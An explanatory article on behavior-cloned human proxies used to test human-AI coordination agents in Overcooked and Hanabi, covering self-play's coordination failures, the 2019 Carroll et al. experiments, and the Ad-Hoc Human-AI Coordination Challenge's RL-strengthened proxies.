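# Behavior-cloned human proxies for evaluating agents that interact with people

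## Why agents that work with people are tested on simulated people

A human proxy is a model, trained on recorded human behavior, that stands in for a person when researchers test an artificial agent. Human proxies come mostly from the study of human-AI coordination, a branch of machine learning that builds agents to share a task with a person, such as cooking in the same kitchen or playing on the same side in a card game. Researchers usually test these agents with only a small number of people, late in the process, and pair them with software for most of the testing. This practice dates to about 2019, when experiments showed that agents trained by playing with copies of themselves worked very well with those copies but often poorly with other partners.

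### Self-play in competition and in cooperation

Self-play trains an agent by having it play with copies of itself. The agent begins with near-random moves, and over millions or billions of steps the training algorithm makes the moves that led to higher scores more likely. The method needs no human data. It has produced programs that play chess, Go and poker better than any person, although human play must have differed a good deal from the play in their training.

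*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to explain why the difference did no harm there but does harm elsewhere. In both trees, the agent moves left or right, and then the person does the same. In the competitive tree, the person wants the agent's score to be low, so the agent compares the lowest score each move could lead to and picks the move where that score is highest. It moves right, which guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 if the person mistakenly chooses the other reply.

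In the cooperative tree both players receive the same score, so the agent assumes the person will make the best reply and goes left, expecting 8. The person makes a mistake again, and the pair gets 1, the lowest score in the tree. If R(a, h) is the score after the agent's move a and the person's reply h, the competitive agent picks the a with the highest minimum of R over h, and the cooperative agent picks the a with the highest maximum. Human error could therefore only raise the competitive agent's score above the 3 it planned for, but could only lower the cooperative pair's score below 8.

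The same reasoning covers games of any size. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If self-play settles, it settles on an equilibrium. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least a certain result, whatever the opponent does. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. Two agents can each play their part of a good equilibrium and still fail together, because the parts come from different equilibria.

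*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces this mismatch to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever without consulting, and they earn 1 point if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, they can expect 0.1 points. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, two sensible strangers should both pull it, because it is the only one that stands out and choosing at random among the other nine gives an expected 0.11. An agent trained by self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner, instead settles on one of the nine 1-point levers. It earns the maximum score of 1.0 in training but usually scores nothing with a separately trained agent, because that agent has usually settled on a different lever.

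However, mixed teams of people and AI agents have done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these teams may have succeeded because of the agents' individual skill, but they did not test this. The explanation is plausible for games where one fast, accurate player can win a fight alone.

Self-play fails to produce zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner never met in training, with no practice together. Hu and colleagues meant a narrow case, where designers who cannot consult one another each build an agent for this purpose and the agents then meet once. Later work mostly includes people among the partners, but Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) keep the older distinction in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* and call play with people ad-hoc teamplay.

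Much of the work on this problem uses best responses. A best response is the policy that gets the highest average score with a given, fixed partner. (A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability for each action.) Hu and colleagues observe that if anyone could accurately predict what people will do, coordinating with them would reduce to finding the best response to that prediction. This makes it appealing to train an agent with a partner model, which is a model of a person. The agent should then be tested with a separate model, because after millions of games with one model it may well have learned that model's quirks.

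### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most of the evidence comes from two games. Carroll and colleagues built the first, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. A chef has six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the chef is facing.

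Overcooked is difficult because of its floor plans. Cramped Room is so small that the chefs easily collide. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is more efficient than carrying them around it, but this method is easy to overlook. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use Overcooked.

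Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who see every hand but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per color in rising order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out all the cards of one color or rank in a partner's hand. A hint uses one of eight tokens, and a discard restores one. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum score is 25. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a wrong card. If it loses all three, it scores zero under the published rules, though many researchers let it keep its points.

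Players have too few tokens to give full information about every card, so they read more into a hint than it literally contains. A player who learns only that a card is red may well play it, reasoning that their partner would not otherwise have used a token. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes such conventions as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. It reports that in public logs of human games, plays failed 26 percentage points less often than the hints and visible cards alone would predict. The logs come from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players probably rely on conventions less.

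Agents in self-play develop their own conventions, which people cannot guess. Some Hanabi agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with each of two agents. A leading self-play agent, which averages about 24 points with a copy of itself, averaged 9.15 with the club members, and the team lost all its lives in 85% of games. Teams kept their points when this happened; under the published rules, the average would have been far lower. The club members' lack of expertise cannot explain the whole drop, because the same people averaged 15.75 with an agent whose training discouraged arbitrary conventions.

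### Testing with people

Nobody could train these agents on live human play alone. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their agents three billion steps of practice, equal to 15 million of the 200-step games that people played in their study. Testing takes far less play. They recruited 73 people online, each of whom played one game with each of six agents and received about $11 for 34 minutes, or some $800 in all. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports paying each participant $7 plus a bonus of up to $3 for a session of about half an hour, including 12 minutes of play.

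That cost would stop few laboratories, but the delay is a greater burden. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) note that a study requires ethics approval, recruitment, coordination and measurement before it produces a result. Researchers who change a training method every few days cannot run such a study for each version. The simulator that Zhang and colleagues used for training runs about 30,000 steps a second, so in a few seconds it can generate as much play as their 73 participants produced.

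Human data is also noisy and can be biased. Bard and colleagues mention fatigue and note that online Hanabi players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the remaining sample. Carroll and colleagues discarded 41 games from a study of 60 people, some because the participant did nothing or the game ended early, and others because the participant mostly obstructed the agent, apparently to see what would break it. Scores also depend on the luck of the deal, so Hu and colleagues had two people play each Hanabi deck, one with each agent, and alternated which agent came first.

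The order of games matters because people learn. Participants in the Overcooked study worked out an agent's habits as they played and adapted to them. A person's fifth game with an agent is therefore a different test from the first. Since nobody can play a first game with the same agent twice, a laboratory that repeats the study has to recruit other people. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rates human partners as high in cost and not reproducible, and human proxies as medium in cost and reproducible. Dizdarević and colleagues offer every research team 1,000 Hanabi games with the same set of proxies, so teams can compare their averages directly.

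### Behavior cloning

The usual way to make a human proxy is behavior cloning (BC), the supervised learning of a policy that maps recorded situations to the actions people took in them. Researchers record people playing together, cut the recordings into pairs of a situation s and the action a that the person took, and fit a model that outputs a probability for every possible action. Fitting means making the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

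L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here N is the number of recorded pairs, and p(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the action the person took. Suppose ten recordings show a chef facing a pot with an onion in hand, and the person pressed "interact" in eight of them and "up" in two. A model that gives these actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.50, which is the lowest possible. A model that gives each action a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

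The formula doesn't include the game's score, so a clone that fits well will reproduce people's detours and mistakes about as often as people make them, as a stand-in should. But the formula also leaves out any situation that nobody recorded, and an unfamiliar agent can easily create such situations. This difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used is called distribution shift. Much of the disagreement about proxies is over how badly it distorts a test.

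### Reward learning

In Overcooked and Hanabi, both players know what earns points. Outside games, an agent often has to find out what a person wants before it can help. In reward learning, a program tries to infer this from the person's feedback. Typically, the person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. From many such choices, the program estimates a reward function, a formula that scores behavior, and the agent then trains to raise that score.

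Benchmarks for reward learning need many answers. A modest benchmark might compare five methods on six tasks and repeat each run ten times to average out luck, for a total of 300 runs. At 1,000 questions a run, someone must give 300,000 answers, which at five seconds each takes over 400 hours. Even if researchers could pay for that work, they could grade an inferred reward function only if they knew the right one, and they cannot observe a person's reward function directly. Benchmarks therefore tend to use scripted teachers, programs that answer by applying a hand-written rule to a known reward function. A scripted teacher contains no human data. The equivalent of an Overcooked clone would be a cloned teacher, trained on recorded human feedback.

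### Four views on the test partner

Researchers broadly agree that an agent's score with its own copy is a poor guide to its score with people, but they disagree about what to test it with instead. Carroll and colleagues use a clone of human behavior, built from different recordings than the partner model used in training. Dizdarević and colleagues also start with a clone, but they first improve it with reinforcement learning, which is practice by trial and error, because a clone alone performs poorly in situations missing from its data. Wang and colleagues consider clones too uniform and not very close to real human behavior, so they generate partners without human data by rewarding agents for varied habits. Kulveit and colleagues would use simulated people for quick screening and real people for any system close to deployment.

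## The case for a test partner cloned from human play

The practice of testing agents with clones goes back to an experiment by Carroll and colleagues. They claimed that an agent trained with even a crude model of people works better with people than an agent that expects its partner to play as it does. To test this in simulation, they used a second clone in place of the real person. Similar reasoning supports using a clone as a test partner. A poor copy of a person can still be useful, because it only has to play more like a person than a copy of the agent does, which is easy to achieve. An agent in self-play settles on habits that no newcomer shares, so even a rough imitation of human play soon creates situations in which those habits fail.

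In Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. People use both, so an agent would stand waiting for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the partner was busy filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, a kitchen where the floor forms a loop, the self-play agents usually allowed for traffic in only one direction during a given part of the task. When they met a person coming the other way, they kept colliding until the person gave way. The researchers saw similar failures with clones and with people, but they present these observations as speculation and did not count how often each failure happened.

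A clone needs very little skill to reveal either problem. It has to use both pots or walk both ways around the loop, and even a few recorded games should contain plenty of that. A program that moved at random would do the same, so the case for cloning also needs a reason to prefer human habits to mere variety. One of the study's authors argues, in the discussion below the blog post *human ai collaboration*, that the wider the range of partners an agent has to be ready for, the less it can coordinate with them. If you and another person must both say "Heads" or both say "Tails" without consulting, you can probably manage it, but with an arbitrary partner you have no hope. In a test with arbitrary partners, knowing what people tend to do would not raise an agent's score.

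Good evidence suggests that clones resemble people more than self-play agents do. Carroll and colleagues tested how well various models predicted the actions of the people in their user study, and found that the clones did decently and the self-play agents did badly. The real gap was wider than the published one, because the self-play agents often gave almost no probability to what the person actually did, and the researchers raised every probability below 0.001 to that value to avoid numerical errors. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) reports a similar comparison on human play in three kitchens, in which a self-play model predicted people no better than chance and a clone did much better.

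### Making the proxy

Carroll and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and recorded them playing in pairs for about 1,200 steps per kitchen. They discarded games that ended early or fell below roughly what one person could score alone, which was 220 points in Cramped Room. They kept 12 games for Forced Coordination, 15 for Counter Circuit, 16 each for Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and 17 for Asymmetric Advantages. The clones imitate reasonably competent pairs, because the filtered data contains few people who wandered about or left the cooking to their partner.

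The researchers randomly split each kitchen's games into two groups, then trained the partner model on one and the human proxy on the other. In Forced Coordination, each model had six games. Each game provides two recordings, one per player, so each model had about 14,400 situation-action pairs. The researchers held back 15% of the data to check the fit.

This was too little data for a network to learn from a full map of the kitchen, so Carroll and colleagues described each situation to the clones with 64 hand-chosen numbers. These cover the player's own position and direction, whether there is an empty counter next to the player, and the relative positions of the other player, the serving counter, the nearest onion, dish, soup and dispensers, and the nearest pot in each state, from empty to ready to serve. The agents that learned by trial and error received the full map. The clone is a network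 with two layers of 64 units and only about 8,700 adjustable weights. Carroll and colleagues also tried a more elaborate imitation method, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the imitator's play from a person's, but plain behavior cloning did better in preliminary tests.

The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. The researchers added a rule that makes a clone take a random action once it has spent three or more steps in the same position, and as far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect. However, people often stand still in this game. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) reports that around 55% of actions are "wait" because the game clock runs so fast. The rule may therefore make a clone take random actions when a person would wait for the soup.

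The researchers trained five partner models and five proxies for each kitchen, starting from different random weights, and picked one of each by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher than the partner model. Clones usually play worse than the people they imitate, so an agent trained with a clone should be expected to meet somewhat better partners when it plays with people. The hand-picked pair reproduces that gap. In the first three kitchens, most clones scored about as well with their own copies as an average person did with another person, but they scored much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

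### Scores with the proxy

Carroll and colleagues paired the proxy with several kinds of agent. One learned by self-play. Another learned in a population of three agents, in which the training program repeatedly replaced the worst with an altered copy of the best. A "human-aware" agent used the same reinforcement learning algorithm as the self-play agent but trained with the partner model. In most kitchens it began with self-play and gradually switched to the partner model, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let the clone do the cooking. The researchers also paired the proxy with the partner model, as an imitation agent.

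Each learned agent played 100 games of 400 steps with the proxy, and the researchers repeated this for five training runs and with the starting positions swapped. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with agents like themselves but far lower with the proxy. They had trouble matching even the imitation agent, whose training had not rewarded it for delivering soup. The human-aware agent scored much higher than both, and the imitation agent mostly scored in between.

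In the study by Carroll and colleagues, the human-aware agent scored higher than the imitation agent, which indicates that it had learned to complement a person as well as play like one. If it had only matched the imitation agent, its success might have come simply from playing like a person. A NeurIPS reviewer thought imitation an inappropriate baseline because the task is to work with a person, not to act like one, but that difference is why the comparison is informative.

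A low score with the proxy has two possible causes. The agent may coordinate badly, or the proxy may be so slow that no partner could do well with it. To separate these, the researchers trained a "gold standard" agent on the proxy itself, so that it had practiced with the very partner it would meet in the test. Let J(a, b) be the average score of a and b as a pair, with S for the self-play agent, P for the proxy and G for the gold standard. The drop in the self-play agent's score then splits into two parts:

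J(S, S) − J(S, P) = [J(S, S) − J(G, P)] + [J(G, P) − J(S, P)]

The first bracket is the score lost because the partner is weaker, and the second is the score lost to poor coordination with that partner. Suppose two self-play agents score 200 together, one of them scores 80 with the proxy, and the gold standard scores 150 with the proxy. Of the 120 points lost, the proxy's limits account for 50 and poor coordination for the other 70. In the experiments, the gold standard scored lower than self-play pairs, as expected with a partner who makes mistakes, but the self-play agent scored far below the gold standard. The human-aware agent came closer, and its remaining shortfall comes from having practiced with a slightly different clone.

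This calculation is one of the better arguments for using a proxy, because nobody could train a gold standard agent with a live person. The ceiling is only approximate, since reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best response. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with the proxy outscored a pair of self-play agents, which would make the first bracket negative. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the proxy was filling a role that reinforcement learning has trouble mastering.

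### Planning with a slightly wrong model

The researchers also tested agents that plan ahead instead of learning by trial and error. Planning takes so much computation that they could test these agents in only two kitchens, where they played 100 steps and multiplied the scores by four. Their joint planner works out a near-optimal plan for both chefs, makes its own first move, observes what the partner did, and plans again. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored even higher than the self-play agents did with their own copies. Its score with the proxy fell far below the gold standard, apparently in large part because each plan assumed a partner who moved without delay.

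A second planner replaced this assumption with a model of the partner. When Carroll and colleagues gave it the proxy itself as that model, so that its predictions were exactly right, performance improved. But it often earned little or nothing with the partner model instead, even though both clones came from the same group of players and the same procedure.

The planner's design mostly explains this. Considering every action the partner might take would have been too slow, so the researchers made the clones always choose their most probable action. Without randomness, a pair that returns to an earlier situation repeats what it did there. Suppose the planner meets the proxy in a narrow passage, and the partner model predicts that the proxy will step aside. The planner waits, but the proxy's most probable action is also to wait. Nothing changes, so the planner makes the same wrong prediction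 at every step until the game ends. A planner with the exact model would have predicted that the proxy would wait and gone another way.

The human-aware agent had trained with the same imperfect partner model, but both that model and the test proxy chose their actions with some randomness, so a deadlock of this kind would usually end after a few steps. The planning result therefore shows the danger of rigid plans based on a model of a person, but it does not show that every small error in such a model is disastrous.

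### The study with 60 people

To check the simulation, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person played with only one of three agents (self-play, population-trained or human-aware), so each agent had about 20 human partners. Everyone played in all five kitchens in the same order.

The human-aware agent scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens. In the other two, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, it roughly matched the better of them. The researchers suspect this is because the clones were very poor models of people in those two kitchens. An analysis of variance found a significant difference among the three agents (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and pairwise tests confirmed the human-aware agent's lead over the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some kitchens, people paired with the human-aware agent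 scored significantly higher than pairs of people did.

The lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people adapt to an odd partner and the proxy cannot. The two sets of results also come from slightly different agents, because the researchers improved their training settings after the user study and updated only the simulation results.

The statistical result depends partly on which games count. The researchers excluded about one game in seven, and when they restored the games with obstructive participants, the test gave F(2,250) = 4.10. They report p < .01 for this test as well, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .018. The lead over the population-trained agent remained significant, while the lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Excluding these games is reasonable if the aim is to measure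 cooperation with someone who is trying to cook, but a deployed agent would also meet people who want to see what breaks it.

One referee of Carroll and colleagues' paper noted that only two kitchens had error bars that did not overlap, so the overall test may hide large differences between kitchens. Another noted that the kitchens came in a fixed order, so people would have had more practice by the later ones. This should not favor any agent, since all three groups followed the same order, but it makes comparisons between kitchens less reliable.

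The human-aware agent may also have done well for a reason that has little to do with people. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it sees a wider variety of situations, which alone could make it more robust. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because training in a population should also bring variety but did not help, and because the joint planner can handle any situation but still did badly with the proxy. These points are fair, although a population of three similar agents offers little variety. As a stronger test, they proposed training one agent on many different kitchens without human data. Zhang and colleagues have since built agents along these lines that work well with people, but did not compare them with a human-aware agent.

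### One pool of players

The most serious weakness in the 2019 simulation is that both clones came from the same small pool of players. They also shared the same 64 features, type of network and rule for getting unstuck. The human-aware agent had therefore trained with a model much like its test partner, while the self-play and population-trained agents had not. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the partner model is probably closer to the proxy than to a real person. Some of the human-aware agent's simulated lead must come from learning how people play, but some may come from learning how this kind of clone plays, which is of no use with people. The best evidence that the agent did learn how people play is the lead it kept in the user study.

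Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, seem to have found the same bias. They designed four new kitchens, kept 28 to 31 human games for each, and tested agents with a panel of 20 partners. Ten were clones trained on held-out games, and ten were hand-built planners with human-like limits, such as slowness and occasional random moves. Agents that had practiced with a mixture of clones and planners scored significantly higher with this panel than agents that had practiced only with clones. But the two groups did about equally well in separate tests of specific awkward situations. The researchers attribute the first group's higher scores to having practiced with the same mixture of partner types as the panel, an advantage that would not carry over to other partners.

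Choosing the proxy by hand causes a smaller problem. Carroll and colleagues chose from five candidates per kitchen and required only a "slightly higher" score, so another laboratory could follow the same procedure and end up with a different proxy. Knott and colleagues left less room for choice. They split the games at random into two groups with similar average scores, and they used ten held-out clones instead of one.

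One reason to select clones by their score is that cross-entropy loss can be a poor guide. Yang and colleagues found this when they cloned play in kitchens randomly generated from about 10 trillion possibilities. They cloned a simulated person, a program with settings fitted to human data or chosen to look human, so they could measure exactly how close a clone came to the original. They recorded one game in each of 40 kitchens and trained on half of them. A plain clone paired with a copy of itself delivered no soup in any of the five test kitchens. A second clone, which started with the weights of a strong self-play agent and learned from the same recordings, scored much closer to the simulated person, yet the two clones had almost identical losses. The plain clone had achieved its low loss mainly by giving too much probability to waiting, the most common action.

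A laboratory that looked only at the loss could adopt a proxy that stands still for most of the game. The score is a useful second check, but Yang and colleagues point out that a clone could pass it perfectly by memorizing the recorded games.

Their experiment also shows that a model of people can be too crude to help. Agents that practiced with the plain clone did worse with the simulated person than self-play agents did, which reverses the 2019 result. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of hand-made features. They gave the network the full game state because no short list of features would have suited so many kitchens. The 2019 clones were good enough because somebody had worked out which 64 numbers mattered in five known kitchens. A team that wants a proxy for a new task has to repeat that work, collect far more recordings, or start the clone from an agent that already knows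 the task. The experiment used clones as training partners, but a clone that never finishes a soup would be an equally poor test partner.

### What an average score misses

Even with a good proxy, the average score alone is misleading. Knott and colleagues borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer specifies an unusual input and the output it should produce. They devised ten kinds of awkward situation for Overcooked. In one, a finished soup has been left on a counter and the agent should deliver it. In another, the partner has stopped moving and the agent should take over the partner's jobs. They kept only cases where the right response was obvious. None of their trained agents scored above 65%, while a hand-built planner with its abilities set to the maximum scored between 75% and 95%, depending on the category.

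When the researchers started practice games from situations that had occurred in human play, the agents passed more unit tests, but their average score with the panel of test partners stayed the same or fell. A team that selected agents by average score would have rejected the more robust ones.

Testing with people would not have solved this problem. Knott and colleagues tried it first and found human play so variable that they would have needed huge samples to learn anything about robustness. Rare situations are also unlikely to come up in a study of ordinary size. Unit tests therefore work best as an addition to proxies and people, and they can cover only the situations somebody has thought of.

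### Use since 2019

Carroll and colleagues released their game, recordings and clones. According to *human ai collaboration*, they spent much time tidying the code so that other researchers would take up the problem. Many did, but they mostly kept the test and dropped the training method. For example, *PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains its agents without any human data, then follows the 2019 protocol by testing them first with a cloned proxy in the five original kitchens and then with 15 people.

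This change makes the proxy a fairer test than it was in 2019. If no agent has practiced with a clone, none has an advantage from knowing how clones behave. A common protocol also lets researchers reuse one another's results. Lou and colleagues, for example, took the scores of several competing methods from an earlier paper. Reusing scores with a proxy is sound as long as both papers used the same clone. Lou and colleagues also reused the human scores, which is riskier because the earlier scores came from different people.

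Researchers still used the protocol regularly in 2026. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, define human-AI evaluation as pairing an agent with proxies learned from human demonstrations or, "when available", with real people. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports scores with a cloned partner in the five kitchens and, separately, results for human participants. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a paper on agents that use language models, also includes the cloned proxy in a standard set of policies, alongside self-play and population-trained agents.

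Zhang and colleagues use the original recordings and a network of the same size, with two layers of 64 units. They train one clone on about 70% of the games and a second, reserved for testing, on the rest. The test clone learned from five games in each of four kitchens and only three in Forced Coordination. Their proposed method scored highest both with this clone and with the people in their study, who played only in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. For the other three kitchens, the clone provides the only evidence of how these agents would do with a person. In one of these, Forced Coordination, the 2019 clones learned from twice as many games and still played much worse than people.

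## The case for strengthening the clone with reinforcement learning

A clone that plays much worse than the people it imitates is an unfair test partner, because its own failures can hide the difference between a good agent and a bad one. The problem is severe in Hanabi, where a team that misplays three cards scores zero. Dizdarević and colleagues trained clones on human games that averaged about 23 points out of 25 and never ended in zero. When each clone played with copies of itself, the two clones for two-player games scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the two for three-player games did so in 66% and 76%. Clones tend to fail this way because an odd move leads to a situation missing from the recorded games, where another odd move is more likely.

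To remedy this, the researchers continued training each clone with reinforcement learning, while penalizing it for departing from the choices it had learned from people. The resulting proxies are the test partners in their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, a public benchmark for Hanabi agents. On this view, a fair partner has to play as well as people do and in a similar style, and training on recordings alone does not make it skilled enough.

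### From clone to proxy

The recordings cover 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the online platform hanab.live. The players follow the H-Group conventions, a written set of rules for giving and reading hints. For example, one rule determines which card a hint is about when the hint points to several.

Each clone is a recurrent network, whose memory lets its choice depend on everything the player has seen and done so far. The researchers randomly shuffled the five colors during training, since a strategy that works for red cards works equally well for blue ones. After each pass through the data, they had the clone play 5,000 games with a copy of itself, and they kept the version with the highest average score. They tried many network settings and chose two clones for each number of players. These clones became the starting points for four proxies.

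Each proxy then played five billion steps with copies of itself. Training minimizes this loss:

L = (1 − λ) · L_IPPO + λ · KL(clone ‖ proxy)

L_IPPO rewards moves that lead to higher scores. It comes from independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. "Independent" means each player learns from its own view of the game and treats its partner as part of the environment. "Proximal" means the algorithm limits how much a single update can change the probability of a move.

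The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proxy's choices are from the clone's. If the clone gives move a the probability c(a) and the proxy gives it p(a) in the same situation, then

KL(clone ‖ proxy) = Σₐ c(a) · log(c(a) / p(a))

Suppose the clone gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the proxy gives them the same probabilities, the penalty is zero. If it nearly always makes the clone's more likely move, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the penalty is 0.43. If it reverses the clone's probabilities, the penalty is 0.83. The weight λ sets the balance between score and imitation. The researchers used 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies and 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones.

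This penalty adds no information about people beyond what the clone learned from the recordings. In a situation the recordings don't cover, the clone's probabilities are only guesses. The penalty keeps the proxy close to those guesses, while the reward moves it toward whatever works with a copy of itself. The proxy can therefore become much more reliable in these situations without behaving more like a person.

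### The price in human likeness

The extra training almost eliminated the collapses. Each of the four proxies scored zero in less than 0.4% of games with its own copies. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points, three to four more than the clones, and the three-player proxies averaged 20.9 and 21.2, about 14 to 16 more. The people in the recordings averaged 23.1 with two players and 22.9 with three, so reinforcement learning brought the proxies to roughly human strength or a little below it.

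Reinforcement learning also made the proxies slightly worse at predicting human moves in games held back from training. Average accuracy fell from 67% to 63% with two players and from 51% to 44% with three. A player takes about 33 turns in a two-player game, so the proxy's top-ranked move matches the person's on about 21 turns, compared with 22 for the clone. Many Hanabi situations allow several sensible moves, and in two-player games the person's move was among the proxy's top four 95% of the time.

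That is a small loss, but the measure covers only situations that people reached by playing with other people. Most of the improvement probably comes from situations that people rarely reached. An agent with unfamiliar habits will often create such situations, and the accuracy figures don't measure whether the proxy acts as a person would in them.

Dizdarević and colleagues trained a new two-player clone to see what the penalty contributes. The clone predicted 67.4% of human moves, and they strengthened it with reinforcement learning using eight penalty weights. The table shows results for six of those weights. Each agent played 5,000 games with a copy of itself.

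| Weight λ | Human moves predicted | Zero-score games | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 0 | 143 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 0 | 247 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 0 | 1,351 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 0 | 1,821 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 3 | 1,564 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 113 | 1,166 |

Without the penalty, the agent became another self-play agent. It never scored zero with its own copy, but it predicted only a third of human moves and coordinated badly with the clone. At a weight of 0.3, the collapses nearly vanished and accuracy fell by less than two points, so the trade-off looks good with two players. The researchers lacked the computing power to repeat the experiment with three players. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the three-player proxies had the weakest penalties and changed the most.

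### Validation without people

Dizdarević and colleagues use three checks to support their claim that the proxies are human-like. One tests how well the proxies predict human moves, and another pairs them with the original clones. A three-player clone that averaged 7.2 points with its own copies averaged 18.9 with two proxies. An agent that started from the same clone but trained without the penalty averaged 4.0 with its own copies and 6.9 with two proxies. The proxies had evidently kept the clone's conventions. However, each proxy starts with a clone's weights and is penalized for moving away from them, so the result mainly shows that reinforcement learning did not erase the conventions the clone had learned.

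The remaining check compares the proxies with the two-player recordings on two averages. The first is how much a player knows about the cards it plays, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (both color and rank), which is 0.44 in the recordings and 0.43 and 0.44 for the proxies. The second is how often a player gives a hint when a token is available, which is 47% in the recordings and 45% and 48% for the proxies. The averages match closely, but players with quite different conventions could produce the same averages.

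The researchers also annotated one game move by move and judged that 88% of the 66 moves followed the H-Group conventions. They describe most of the mistakes as human-like, because the proxies seemed to confuse one convention with another. This explanation is less convincing for three turns in a row when one player failed to play a blue 3 that its partner had marked as playable.

A proxy could easily lose rare conventions without changing either average. In a "finesse", a player gives a hint about one card to get a partner to play a different card, which has received no hints. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 such plays in public games from hanab.live. Based on the hints and visible cards alone, almost 70% of them should have failed, but fewer than 6% did. Plays that respond to a hint about another card make up only about 2% of plays in the challenge's public games. Fukushima and Puphal also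 found that clones of human play kept the conventions people share with artificial agents but lost those specific to people. This result concerns clones in general, and reinforcement learning would give the proxy little incentive to recover a convention that its own copy does not use.

The recordings may also show better play than is typical of people. Fukushima and Puphal's sample from the same platform averaged 18.5 points, and about a fifth of its games scored less than 13, the lowest score in the challenge's public two-player games. A proxy that almost never loses all its lives plays more like the people in the selected recordings than like the site's players in general.

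Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the ultimate validation is play with people, which they leave to future work. No study published by late 2026 appears to have carried out this validation. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played Hanabi with another person and with two artificial agents, but the study was designed to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems.

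*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much less often plays fail than the hints and visible cards alone would predict, and this measure would suit such a study. The difference was 26 points in human pairs and 16 points when people played with three older Hanabi agents, ranging from 6 to 24 across the three depending on how the agent chose its hints. If the same people did about as well on this measure with a proxy as with another person, that would be good evidence that the proxy's hints mean what human hints mean. The study would need to test the same people with both partners because the paper's human pairs came from a different population than the people who played with the agents.

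### A related method tested with people

The closest evidence from human partners comes from *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They used a similar penalty to build agents that work with people, so their improved models of people served as partner models, not as test partners. Their clone learned from about 235,000 two-player games, unfiltered by score, from the general gaming site Board Game Arena, and averaged 19.7 points when playing with a copy of itself.

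To model stronger players, they added search. Before each move, the program played out thousands of simulated continuations to estimate the final score Q(a) that move a would lead to. It then weighed this estimate against the clone's probability c(a):

P(a) ∝ c(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

A large λ keeps the choice close to the clone, and a small λ favors the score. The researchers generated 250,000 games with a range of λ values and trained a new model on them that takes λ as an input to set its level of skill. The new model averaged between 21.8 and 22.7 points when paired with a copy of itself. They then trained an agent to partner with this model, with a lighter penalty for unusual moves, and added search during play. For comparison, they trained an ordinary best response to the plain clone.

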